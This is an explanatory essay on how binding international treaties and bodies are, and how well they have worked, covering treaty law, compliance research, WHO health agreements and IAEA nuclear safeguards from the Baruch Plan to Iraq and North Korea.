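# Track record and binding force of multilateral bodies governing powerful technologies

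## What makes an international body binding, and how is its success judged?

A multilateral body is an organisation or standing arrangement through which three or more states act together. States have created such bodies to manage nuclear energy, chemical and biological weapons, ozone-depleting chemicals, greenhouse gases and civil aviation, and since 2019 they have created several for artificial intelligence. Some can send inspectors into factories, while others meet once a year and publish a statement. People who compare these bodies usually want to know whether they are binding and whether they work, but "binding" and "work" can each mean more than one thing.

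Here, a rule is binding if a state that breaks it breaches international law. No world police force enforces such rules, but Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, point out that virtually no international institution would count as law if law required a sovereign to enforce it by coercion. When a state breaks a binding rule, an injured state can make a legal claim, demand reparation and take proportionate steps of its own, such as withdrawing trade concessions. Under a non-binding text, it can only complain and apply political pressure. Abbott and colleagues considered it an open question whether this difference changes much in practice. They think governments believe it does, mainly because governments take care over the wording.

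### The life of a treaty

Most binding rules between states come from treaties. The rules about treaties are set out in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), itself a treaty, which came into force in 1980. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever the agreement is called. States often call a document a "declaration" to signal that they intend no legal duty, as the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* notes of the 1992 Rio Declaration on environment and development. But the 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty. The test is whether the parties meant to bind themselves, which can be hard to establish. The ICLRC, a Russian centre for international law, observes that the International Court of Justice recently had to consider the distinction between treaties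 and non-binding documents in a case between Gabon and Equatorial Guinea.

A treaty often starts with a few states. A founding-member coalition is a limited group of states that sets up a body and writes its first rules, leaving others free or invited to join later. At the end of the talks, the negotiators adopt the text, which fixes its wording. By default, adoption at an international conference takes the votes of two-thirds of the states present and voting, so a text can be adopted over a state's objection. Adoption does not commit any state to the treaty's substance.

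The next step is signature. Under most multilateral treaties, a signing state signals that it intends to take further steps toward joining but takes on no positive duties, as the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012) explains. Article 18 of the Vienna Convention does require it to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. If a treaty required the return of looted paintings, for example, a signatory that burned them before ratifying would breach article 18, but one that merely kept them in its museum would probably not. A state can end this duty by making clear that it does not intend to become a party.

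Ratification is a state's formal consent to be bound by a treaty. The term is also used for domestic approval, which may require a parliamentary vote. Internationally, the government ratifies by depositing a signed document with the treaty's depositary, the state or office that keeps its records (the UN Secretary-General for more than 550 treaties). Only this deposit counts as consent towards other states, so parliamentary approval is not enough if the government never deposits the document. Treaties generally set no deadline for ratification, and a state can leave a treaty signed but unratified for decades.

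Even a ratified treaty binds nobody to its main provisions until it enters into force. Its negotiators choose the conditions for that. The 1967 protocol on refugees needed six states to join, and the statute of the International Criminal Court needed sixty. The 2006 agreement on tropical timber used shares of votes and of world imports. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests needs ratification by 44 named states, so any one of them can hold it up. If a treaty sets no conditions, all the negotiating states must consent to be bound before it enters into force. A treaty already in force normally survives if its membership later falls below the number required.

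From that date, each party must perform the treaty in good faith and cannot use its domestic law to excuse a breach. States outside the treaty have no obligations under it unless they consent, though a treaty rule can later bind them by becoming customary law. A state that joins later does so by accession, a single step with the same legal effect as ratification, and accepts the text as others wrote it. Amendments bind only the parties that accept them, unless the treaty sets a different rule.

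States can also withdraw from treaties. According to Abbott and colleagues, most arms control agreements let a party withdraw if, in its own judgement, "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, the Vienna Convention does not allow withdrawal unless the parties intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A state withdrawing on either ground must give at least twelve months' notice.

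### Working before the treaty is in force

Years can pass between a treaty's signature and its entry into force. One way states use this time is provisional application, under article 25 of the Vienna Convention, in which they agree to apply all or part of a treaty before the formalities are complete. They may do so because the matter is urgent or because they want to build trust first.

States can choose whether to apply a treaty provisionally, before it enters into force, but doing so creates a legally binding obligation unless they agree otherwise. According to the *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021) by the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for codifying international law, a state that breaches this obligation incurs international responsibility just as it would under a treaty in force. Stopping is different, because a state can normally end provisional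 application by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party. The Commission considered adding a minimum notice period and decided against it. Provisional application can also last a long time. The Commission mentions commodity agreements that never entered into force but that states continued to apply provisionally past their original end dates.

A preparatory commission is a temporary body that hires inspectors, writes their manual and buys their instruments before a treaty takes effect, so that inspections can begin once it does. It can have a legal basis separate from the unratified treaty. The CTBTO's *The Preparatory Commission* recounts that the signatories of the nuclear test ban created theirs by a separate resolution. Every signatory belongs to it and owes yearly dues, whether or not it has ratified the treaty, so states help pay for a monitoring system before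 the ban binds them.

Both devices allow early operational activity, in which a body inspects, monitors, funds, assesses or sets standards before its legal powers or membership are complete. A body can do some of this even when no treaty is expected, if the states concerned give it access.

### A binding treaty can create a body that binds nobody

A treaty can be binding even when the recommendations of the body it creates are not. Suppose a treaty founds a council, obliges member states to pay dues and file a yearly report, and empowers the council to issue recommendations. A state that withholds its dues breaks the law, but a state can ignore every recommendation without doing so.

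Binding treaties often create bodies that cannot make binding decisions. The UN Charter is a binding treaty, but the General Assembly it created has no formal power to legislate and mostly makes recommendations. The Charter also created the Security Council, which can issue binding orders and required Iraq to accept weapons inspections, destroy weapons and pay compensation. Calling a body "binding" is therefore unclear unless one specifies whether the term refers to its founding treaty or its later decisions.

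Recommendations can also acquire legal force indirectly. The World Bank, for example, writes its own policies on matters such as environmental assessment. Abbott and colleagues note that these become legally binding on a borrower once the Bank includes them in a loan agreement.

### Obligation, precision, delegation

The same five scholars proposed describing such arrangements along three dimensions instead of sorting them into two categories. Each dimension is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others.

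*Obligation* is the extent to which a rule legally binds. The scale runs from an unconditional duty in a ratified treaty down to a text that expressly denies any intent to create duties. Much treaty law falls in between. The climate framework convention requires its parties to act on emissions, but only after considering their own development priorities and circumstances. The charter of the International Monetary Fund requires members to "endeavor" to follow certain economic policies. Both provisions are binding, but a breach of either would be hard to prove.

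*Precision* is how clearly a rule specifies the conduct it requires. It matters more in international law than in domestic law, because there is seldom a court to interpret a vague rule, so the states bound by it interpret it for themselves. When a body does have authority to interpret the rules, vagueness gives it more power. At the 1998 conference that founded the International Criminal Court, the United States pressed for exact definitions of each crime to limit the court's discretion.

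*Delegation* is the authority that states give third parties to interpret rules, settle disputes, carry out the agreement or make further rules. For settling disputes, delegation ranges from political bargaining alone to courts whose judgments are binding. For making and implementing rules, it ranges from simply a forum for negotiation, through recommendations and public monitoring, to binding regulations with central enforcement.

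The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water imposes strong, precise obligations but delegates almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on European security, was moderately precise and expressly not binding.

Two invented bodies show how the scoring works. The Dam Safety Organisation is based on a treaty that thirty states have ratified. Each party "shall take appropriate measures" to keep its dams safe, and a yearly conference may adopt recommendations. The Dam Inspection Group is based on a declaration by five governments that states it creates no legal duties. The declaration also provides that the Group's staff engineers will examine every dam above 50 metres once every 24 months, against a published checklist, and will post the results online.

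| | Dam Safety Organisation | Dam Inspection Group |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | High: a duty in a ratified treaty | Lowest: the text denies any legal duty |
| Precision | Low: "appropriate measures" | High: fixed height, interval and checklist |
| Delegation: disputes | Lowest: governments bargain | Lowest: governments bargain |
| Delegation: rules and implementation | Low: recommendations | Moderate: monitoring and publicity |

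Abbott and colleagues give obligation the most weight in judging how "legalized" a body is, but for this particular pair of profiles they decline to say which ranks higher without knowing the details of each case. They also hold that more legalization is not better in itself. Their scores deliberately leave out whether anybody obeys, because a scale that counted obedience as part of legalization could not be used to test whether legalization produces obedience. So the table cannot show which body's dams are safer.

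### Compliance, effectiveness and influence

Compliance and effectiveness can easily occur without each other. Compliance is behaviour that matches the rule, whatever caused it, while effectiveness is the change in behaviour or outcome that the treaty or body caused.

Take a state that promises in a treaty to cut its emissions by 5%. Its old coal plants are closing anyway, and without the treaty its emissions would have fallen by 8%. They duly fall by 8%. The state has complied in full, with room to spare, and the treaty has achieved nothing:

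effect = actual cut − cut without the treaty = 8% − 8% = 0.

If the same state promises a 20% cut and manages 15%, it has broken its promise but still cut 7 percentage points more than it would have done anyway. If the treaty is the reason, the broken promise achieved more than the kept one. The two promises differ in depth, which is how far an agreement departs from what states would have done anyway, and the first had none. In an example from Abbott and colleagues, drivers who normally go at 50 miles per hour will obey a limit of 55 without slowing down, while a vague instruction to drive slowly might bring them down to 40. Compliance figures alone are therefore weak evidence of a treaty's effect, though scholars disagree about how weak.

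The 8% in the subtraction is the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the treaty. Nobody can observe it, so researchers have to estimate it, for instance from the state's own earlier trend or from similar states that did not join.

Comparing members with outsiders runs into the selection problem, because states tend to join treaties they already mean to obey. For example, six of ten states might already be on course to cut emissions by 8%, and the other four to make no cut. If only the six join a treaty with a 5% target, every member will comply and the treaty will appear to have caused the whole difference between the two groups, although its true effect is zero. Following each state over time helps somewhat, but a newly elected government may both join the treaty and close the coal plants, in which case emissions fall after ratification but not because of it. The bias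 runs the other way if the states with the worst problem join to get help, since members will then look bad next to outsiders even where the treaty is doing some good.

Influence is the weight that states and firms give to a body's decisions, findings or standards, whether or not they are binding. If an insurer in a sixth country refuses to cover any dam that fails the Dam Inspection Group's checklist, the Group has influence over people who never signed its declaration. This influence doesn't show that the Group is effective, because the insurer's old checklist may have been just as strict, in which case the engineers would have made the same repairs without the Group.

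The same doubt applies to early operational activity. States may let a body start work early because they already intend to cooperate, so high compliance later could result from the early work or from that intention.

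## Do international treaties usually achieve their aims?

States have made more than 250,000 treaties, and researchers have measured the effects of only a tiny fraction of them. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman and colleagues (2022) tried to gather all those measurements. They searched eleven databases, screened 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative studies of treaties between three or more states. Of these, 82 reported their results in enough detail to be combined statistically in a meta-analysis, which covered 53 treaties.

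The studies measured things as unlike as trade flows, child labour and torture, so the team converted the results to a common scale, the Z-statistic:

Z = estimated effect ÷ standard error of the estimate.

The standard error is roughly how far the estimate is likely to differ from the true value by chance. If a study finds that a treaty cut emissions by 4%, with a standard error of 2 percentage points, its Z is 4 divided by 2, or 2. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when Z is above 1.96 or below -1.96, because a treaty with no effect would produce such a value only about one time in twenty.

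Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. In the other five fields (environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security), the pooled results showed no significant effect in the intended direction. According to Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, two of the largest intended effects on social outcomes came from a trade agreement. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization, was associated with less child labour and easier migration to new member countries. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, with poorer human rights practices, no gain in health and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, since they face few consequences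 for ignoring them.

The team also compared four design features: enforcement mechanisms, complaint procedures, oversight and transparency rules. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement mechanisms were associated with better results. In the Nautilus interview *Do International Treaties Work?*, co-author Mathieu Poirier describes an enforcement mechanism as one that allows a court, committee or other legal authority to impose a specific sanction, such as a fine or expulsion. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without one, perhaps because a government can respond to a broken trade promise by raising its own tariffs, even if the treaty doesn't provide for it. This exception applies to treaties, not to the finance bodies that rely on non-binding standards.

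Treaties negotiated through economic organisations such as the WTO or the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had measurable effects, while those negotiated through UN agencies did not. Effects also seemed to shrink as the forum grew, and in the Nautilus interview Poirier puts the favourable size at fewer than about five countries. A large forum that works by consensus may have to weaken a text until every country can accept it. But the countries in a small forum may also be like-minded from the start, in which case agreement was easy anyway and the forum's size doesn't explain it.

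The last main finding is that studies measuring a treaty's effect from its signature found the largest changes. In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman reports much smaller effects from ratification and none from entry into force. Hoffman's explanation is that impactful treaties work by socialisation, in which officials meet, campaigners and newspapers pay attention, and governments come to see some conduct as normal. On this account, the legal duty adds little because it arrives after this process.

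Elsig and Milewicz, who study why states sign treaties, argue that taking part in negotiations gives diplomats an incentive to support the text, which makes signature more likely. States that helped write a treaty may also have planned to act on it. Different studies chose different starting points, often for different treaties, so comparing their results doesn't follow one set of treaties from signature to entry into force.

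### What the averages can hide

The Z-statistic makes unlike outcomes comparable, but it mixes the size of an effect with the precision of its measurement. A treaty that cuts emissions by 4%, with a standard error of 2 points, gets the same Z as one that cuts them by 0.4%, with a standard error of 0.2 points. Standard errors also shrink as data accumulate, so the same effect yields a Z ten times as large with a hundred times as many independent observations. Trade economists often have yearly figures for thousands of pairs of countries, while human rights researchers have one score per country per year, based on somebody's reading of reports. Better data could therefore explain part of the gap between trade treaties and the rest. It's hard to tell how large that part is, but better data can't explain why some estimates show human rights treaties having the opposite of their intended effect.

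"No measured effect" is a weaker claim than "no effect". Suppose a treaty cuts emissions by 3% and a study measures this with a standard error of 2 percentage points. The expected Z is 1.5, so such a study would miss statistical significance about two times in three. Pooling four independent studies of that treaty in a meta-analysis would lower the standard error to 1 and raise the expected Z to 3. But the 82 studies cover 53 treaties in six fields, so there are few for any one treaty. Poirier and Hoffman concede that many treaties have "either not worked or have been insufficiently studied", which is a weaker claim than the "mostly failed" in the 2022 paper's title.

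Pooling can also hide the treaties that work, because one effective treaty and several ineffective ones can average out to a result close to zero. MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships, belongs to a field in which the synthesis found no measurable benefit. Yet tankers now carry more than 99% of oil to its specifications, according to a commentary in the Taipei Times (2024), which credits the rule that ships below standard may not enter ports. That figure measures compliance, so on its own it is weak evidence that the treaty works. Ronald Mitchell's *Regime Design Matters* (1994) provides better evidence by comparing rules within the same regime. It found that tanker owners often ignored limits on discharging oil at sea, where they were unlikely to be caught, but installed the costly equipment that other rules required, which any port inspector could see. Both kinds of rule applied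 to the same industry and the same sea, so the difference is hard to attribute to the kind of state that joins. For security treaties, too, studies of single agreements such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty are more informative than the average.

The finding on enforcement is more credible because the team planned to look for it before seeing the data. The published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, lists enforcement, policy field and the number of countries among the comparisons to make. It defined enforcement more broadly than the finding does, however, to include "naming and shaming" along with fines and legal penalties. Planning the comparison in advance also doesn't remove the selection problem. Governments may accept sanctions mainly where they already expect to keep their promises, and treaties with sanctions would then do better even if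 the sanctions were never used.

Evidence on human rights treaties can be badly misleading in either direction. Respect for human rights has changed over decades for reasons that have little to do with any treaty, while ratifications have accumulated. Chilton and Posner, two legal scholars, plot ratifications of the Convention against Torture against a worldwide index of repression from 1950 to 2010 and warn that such long trends can make a treaty look effective when it isn't. Christopher Fariss, a political scientist, built that index to correct for the opposite bias. Monitors have become stricter and better informed, so the same conduct now gets a worse rating than it once did. This bias could affect one of the bad results for the Convention on the Rights of the Child, a fall in ratings based on Amnesty International's reports. Nearly every state has also ratified that convention, so researchers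 have almost no non-members to compare with its members. The evidence that it did harm is therefore weak, as is any evidence that it helped.

The evidence that trade treaties achieve their aims is firmer, but not consistent. Campos, Larch and colleagues, in *Does the WTO promote trade?*, collected 2,547 estimates from 71 papers and found that they varied widely in size, sign and significance. They saw no sign of publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish striking results rather than null ones. The first study in this debate had found no significant effect, which made null results as publishable as positive ones. On investment, Drabek and Iwasaki pooled 1,099 estimates from 41 studies and found that agreements to protect foreign investors, whether bilateral or multilateral, were associated with more foreign direct investment on average.

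### High compliance, shallow promises?

The synthesis seems to conflict with an older observation that states keep most of their treaty commitments. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) gave the classic explanation. Governments cannot reassess whether every rule serves their interests each time it applies, so they follow rules by default. The text usually suits them because they negotiated it, and officials feel that they ought to keep agreements. When a state falls short, the cause is usually ambiguous text, a need for more time, or a lack of the money, staff or control over its own citizens needed to comply, rather than cheating.

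The managerial school considers punishment mostly a waste. Sanctions also hurt the states that impose them, and taking away a country's trade privileges does not give its ministry a laboratory it lacks. The school instead favors clarifying the rule, publishing what every state is doing, and paying for the laboratory. It also holds that a treaty needs only an "acceptable" level of compliance, which depends on what the treaty is meant to protect.

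Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, accepted most of these facts and rejected the advice. Compliance is high, they replied, often because states write treaties that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. Enforcement then looks unnecessary because there is little to enforce. The logic fits into one line. A government that looks only at its own costs keeps a promise if

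p × c ≥ g,

where g is its gain from breaking the promise, c is the cost of the punishment, and p is the chance that the punishment arrives. If breaking a shallow promise gains a government $1 million, a one-in-ten chance of losing $10 million is enough to deter it. If the promise is deep and breaking it gains $50 million, the same one-in-ten chance must threaten a loss of $500 million. A thousand kept promises of the shallow sort cannot show how much enforcement a deep one would need.

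The two camps agree on the compliance rate but disagree about what would happen if states promised more. Where the problem is capacity, Chayes and Chayes have the better remedy, since threats cannot give a government capacity it lacks. But their explanations do not fit the 1999 Gothenburg Protocol, an agreement on air pollution. Its language was clear and undisputed, the parties had adequate time, and those with more political capacity complied no better than the rest.

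The 2022 synthesis supports Downs and colleagues on the whole. Outside trade and finance, it found little evidence that treaties changed behaviour or outcomes, except where they allowed violators to be punished. Transparency and oversight, which the managerial school recommends, made no measurable difference. However, the four design features it compared did not include money or technical help, so it did not test the most practical part of the managerial programme.

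### Article VIII: constraining or screening?

The most careful test of the argument about selection used a rule of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Article VIII of the Fund's charter forbids members to restrict payments for everyday international transactions, such as imports or interest on loans, or to run several exchange rates at once, unless the Fund approves. A transitional clause, Article XIV, lets new members keep existing restrictions until they notify the Fund that they accept Article VIII, and some waited decades. Researchers can therefore compare members that had accepted Article VIII with members that had not yet done so, using the Fund's records of which members restrict payments.

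Beth Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, found that states which had accepted Article VIII were less likely to restrict payments, even after accounting for economic conditions that encourage restrictions. States were also more likely to comply when others in their region did. Simmons argued that acceptance puts a government's reputation at stake, because investors are more alarmed by a country that restricts payments after promising not to than by one that never promised.

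*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) argues that governments tended to lift their restrictions on payments before they accepted Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's Articles of Agreement, not as a result of accepting it. The Fund's staff discouraged governments from accepting the article until they had removed their restrictions and looked able to manage without them. Acceptance would then be a sign that a government was already able to comply. Some of what makes a government ready, such as a determined finance minister, does not show up in the data. Von Stein therefore estimated equations for acceptance and for payment restrictions together, allowing the unmeasured causes of each to be related. Most of the apparent effect of the legal commitment disappeared.

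Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in the same journal that year, in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*. They objected that von Stein's estimates depended on strong assumptions about how the unmeasured causes behave. They instead matched states that had accepted Article VIII with similar states that had not, and still found the effect. But matching can only pair states on measured characteristics, so it can miss the influence of a determined finance minister, which von Stein's method tries to account for.

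Simmons and Hopkins also argued, independently of the statistics, that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. The Fund may admit only governments that are ready, and acceptance may still keep them compliant in a crisis. A commitment may also change behaviour before a government makes it. If a government removes its restrictions in order to qualify, the article has had an effect, but a study that measures change only from acceptance onward will miss it. This might account for some of the missing effects of ratification and entry into force in the 2022 synthesis.

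### A binding and a voluntary agreement on health

If legal duty constrains states, a binding agreement should achieve more than a voluntary one. The World Health Organization (WHO) has produced one of each, neither with meaningful penalties. Its Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, adopted in 2003, binds 181 countries and promotes measures such as tobacco taxes, smoke-free public places and advertising bans. Its 2010 code on recruiting health workers is voluntary and discourages rich countries from actively recruiting doctors and nurses from countries critically short of them.

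*Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control on global cigarette consumption* (Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues, 2019) uses data from 1970 to 2015 for 71 countries that together account for over 95% of the world's cigarette consumption. Consumption per adult had been falling since about 1985, so the study tests whether it fell faster after the 2003 treaty. It estimates what consumption would have been without the treaty in two ways. The first, an interrupted time series, extends the earlier trend and checks for a break at the date of the treaty. The second predicts each country's consumption from its economy, politics, tobacco industry and level of development, using the relationships that held before 2003, and compares the forecast with actual consumption.

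Neither method showed cigarette consumption falling faster after 2003. In the time series, the yearly fall after 2003 was about 24 cigarettes per adult smaller than the earlier trend implied, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 49. In the forecasting method, consumption in 2008 was 150 cigarettes per adult above the prediction, which was within the 95% range because the gap was below 364. Using 1999, when negotiations began, or the year in which the treaty started to bind each country did not change the result. The larger early effects reported in the synthesis therefore do not appear here, although the negotiation was long and much publicised.

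The world total combines opposite results in richer and poorer countries. By 2013, adults in high-income countries smoked over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than the forecast, while adults in low- and middle-income countries smoked over 500 more. Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues offer several explanations. Rising incomes made cigarettes affordable in poorer countries. The European Union required strict tobacco control from states that wanted to join, a much stronger incentive than any in the convention. Tobacco companies may also have moved their marketing to countries with weaker rules. If the treaty encouraged that move, it caused some harm along with any benefit.

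This is decent evidence against a large, quick worldwide effect, and weaker evidence against a small or slow one. Nearly every country joined, so there was no proper comparison group. The time series analysis also assumes that, without the treaty, the yearly fall would have kept growing by 1.67 cigarettes per adult each year. That is a demanding standard, because a steady decline would count as a slowdown. National studies show that the recommended policies reduce smoking where governments carry them out, but it remains unproven that the treaty made governments do so sooner.

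The convention's binding form did have one benefit that cigarette counts don't measure. When Philip Morris brought an investment claim against Uruguay over its packaging rules, the convention was of "paramount importance" to the defence, according to *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*. Uruguay won in 2016. A treaty can help a government defend strict rules it already wants against companies, even if it doesn't persuade other governments to adopt them.

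The evidence on the recruitment code is much thinner. Four years after the code's adoption, Tam, Edge and Hoffman (2016), in *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment*, sent a survey to 393 officials, researchers and recruiters in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States. Only 44 (about 11%) replied. Eighteen of them were largely unaware of the code, although their organisations handled work such as workforce planning and the licensing of foreign doctors. Twenty-one knew of no changes they expected from the code, while four expected some. Asked about voluntary codes in general, ten respondents called them ineffective, three called them effective, and most called them "somewhat" effective.

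A survey of impressions can't establish how the WHO code affected migration, and people who didn't respond may know even less about the code than those who did. Other figures also suggest that it had little effect, though. In the WHO's first round of reporting, in 2012, only 37 of 193 member states reported taking steps to implement the code, and nobody checked their answers. Tam and colleagues contrast this with a British code from 2001, under which a recruitment agency that broke the rules could lose its business with the National Health Service. The share of new doctors in Britain who had trained abroad fell from 74.7% in 2003 to 45.2% in 2007. The British code can't account for all of that fall, because many other things affect where doctors move.

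There is therefore no evidence that either WHO agreement had a large effect, but one was tested with a serious statistical analysis and the other only with a small survey. Hoffman co-wrote both studies and the 2022 synthesis, so the three are not independent checks on one another. The comparison doesn't support the idea that being binding was enough for a treaty to change behaviour worldwide, but the evidence is too unequal to rule out that the binding treaty did more than the voluntary code.

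## How well have international bodies limited the spread of nuclear weapons?

The WHO's two agreements carried no meaningful penalties, but the first plan for international control of nuclear energy depended on penalties. In January 1946 the UN General Assembly's first resolution created an Atomic Energy Commission, made up of the Security Council's members and Canada. That June the American delegate, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented the commission with what became known as the Baruch Plan.

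The plan called for an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every nuclear activity dangerous to world security, from uranium mining to the production of bomb material. Governments and companies could still do safer work, such as medical research, under the Authority's licence and inspection. The idea came from American officials and scientists who doubted that inspection alone could work. A plant that makes reactor fuel can often make bomb material too, so an inspector in a nationally owned plant would have to guess at the owner's intentions. If the Authority alone could lawfully run such plants, finding one under anyone else's control would prove a violation.

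Baruch added penalties that states would agree on in advance for offences such as possessing a bomb, separating bomb material or interfering with the Authority's work. Under his plan, no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect an offender, and the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would ban nuclear weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, then work out the details of control. The Soviet Union had good reason to object to Baruch's plan, under which states friendly to Washington would have held a majority in the Authority, run mines and plants on Soviet soil, and been able to punish the Soviet Union without its consent, while the United States kept the world's only bombs for an unspecified period. The Soviet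 government was also secretly building a bomb, and might have refused any plan that stopped it from finishing.

In December 1946 the Commission endorsed the substance of the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. It wrote three reports but never produced a treaty. The Soviet Union vetoed the reports in the Security Council in 1948, and the Commission suspended its work in July 1949, a month before the first Soviet nuclear test. In Downs and colleagues' terms, the plan combined a very deep promise with strong punishment, and the Soviet Union, one of the two states it most needed to bind, refused it.

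### The weaker bargain that states accepted

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) grew out of President Eisenhower's 1953 Atoms for Peace proposal, which offered to share civilian nuclear technology. Its statute came into force in 1957. Its job is to promote peaceful uses of nuclear energy and to check that states do not divert nuclear technology to military use, but it owns no mines or power plants itself. The statute did not oblige members to open all their nuclear plants to inspection, so at first the Agency could inspect only projects that it had assisted or that states had placed under its supervision.

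The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, made inspection a general duty for most of its members. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote much of the text together. The treaty lets the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons, but obliges them to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspection in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The disarmament obligation is less precise than the promise not to acquire weapons, since it sets no deadline or numerical target. Any member can leave on three months' notice under a withdrawal clause typical of arms control treaties. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

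This bargain dropped the two things the Soviet Union had objected to most, foreign ownership and punishment that no country could veto. It left the dangerous plants under national control, so it relied on the inspections that Baruch's advisers had doubted.

### How safeguards work

Safeguards are the IAEA's checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Each NPT member without nuclear weapons signs a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, and this agreement is itself a binding treaty. The state declares all its nuclear material and describes the design of each facility, and inspectors check that the building matches the description. Since the 1990s, states have had to report a new plant as soon as they decide to build it, instead of about six months before the first nuclear material arrives.

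The operator then keeps accounts of the material, much as a bank does of money. At each stocktaking, inspectors compare the books with what is physically there:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock.

At an ordinary power reactor, which holds its fuel in countable bundles, the difference between the recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material should be zero. At a plant that processes powders, liquids or gases, it rarely is, because every measurement has some error. Suppose a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its yearly balance has a standard error of 1%, or 80 kg. For inspectors to have a 95% chance of detecting a theft from a single yearly balance, with only a 5% chance of a false alarm, the loss would have to be at least about 260 kg, or 3.3 standard errors.

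The IAEA measures nuclear material in "significant quantities". A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which the Agency cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The Agency also sets target times for detecting a diversion, based on how long a state would need to turn each material into a weapon.

| Material | Significant quantity | Target time for detection |
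|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

Uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. Enrichment raises that share. The IAEA classes uranium as highly enriched from 20% upwards, and weapons typically use about 90%. The Associated Press article *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (Liechtenstein, 2026) puts Iran's stock at 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. At 60%, that stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between 10 and 11 significant quantities of 25 kg each. This fits the warning by the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, that Iran could make as many as ten bombs from it if it chose to.

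Because accounts alone miss small thefts at large plants, inspectors also put seals on containers and cameras in storerooms. If the seal is intact and the recording has no gaps, they don't have to measure the contents again. The Agency calls this continuity of knowledge. If that continuity is lost, inspectors have to determine again what is there, which may be impossible if the material has moved. Inspectors visit on a schedule and sometimes at short notice. They also wipe surfaces with cloths to collect dust, because a few microscopic particles can show what a plant has been enriching.

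IAEA safeguards work best for material and places that the state has declared. The Agency can demand a "special inspection" elsewhere, but it has hardly ever done so. In 1997 it therefore offered states an Additional Protocol, under which they also report on uranium mines, centrifuge workshops and fuel-related research. Inspectors can also visit undeclared locations, often on 24 hours' notice. The protocol binds only states that bring it into force, and about 140 have.

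If inspectors find a violation, the director general reports it to the IAEA's Board of Governors. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), 13 of the Board's 35 seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology, and the General Conference of all members elects states to the other 22 for two years. The Board calls on the state to correct the violation and reports the violation to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. The Agency can also withdraw its technical help and suspend the state's membership rights.

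The IAEA's inspectors can't force their way into a site, and its Board can't impose trade sanctions or order military action. As *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) points out, enforcement therefore often depends on the preferences of powerful states. Only the Security Council can make sanctions binding on all UN members, and any of its five permanent members can veto them. Those members are also the five states that the NPT allows to have nuclear weapons.

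### Iraq, North Korea and Syria

*What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?*, a paper on nuclear verification, suggests that three things may make an arms control agreement viable: the ability to detect a significant violation, timely detection, and the response to the violation. The states that ran secret nuclear programmes while party to the NPT exposed weaknesses in all three.

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. In the 1980s inspectors visited its declared research reactors near Baghdad about twice a year and found the declared fuel in place. Iraq was meanwhile secretly developing ways to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings on the same site, which inspectors did not routinely enter. The IAEA learned the scale of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere and to destroy what they found. Inspections had failed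 badly to detect the programme, and enforcement then worked only because Iraq had just lost a war that was fought over its invasion of Kuwait and had nothing to do with safeguards.

The later inspections in Iraq were much better. Backovsky and Bryson's *Going Nuclear?* describes how, in 2003, the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, contradicted the United States by telling the Security Council that his inspectors had found no nuclear weapons. The Agency had too little influence to stop the United States from invading, but the American search afterwards also found no active nuclear weapons programme.

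Inspectors detected North Korea's violation within months of being let in in 1992, seven years after the country joined the treaty. North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion, but the IAEA's analysis of samples implied that it had done so several times. When the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. The IAEA's Board reported the case to the Security Council in 1993. China opposed sanctions, and the Council only asked North Korea to reconsider.

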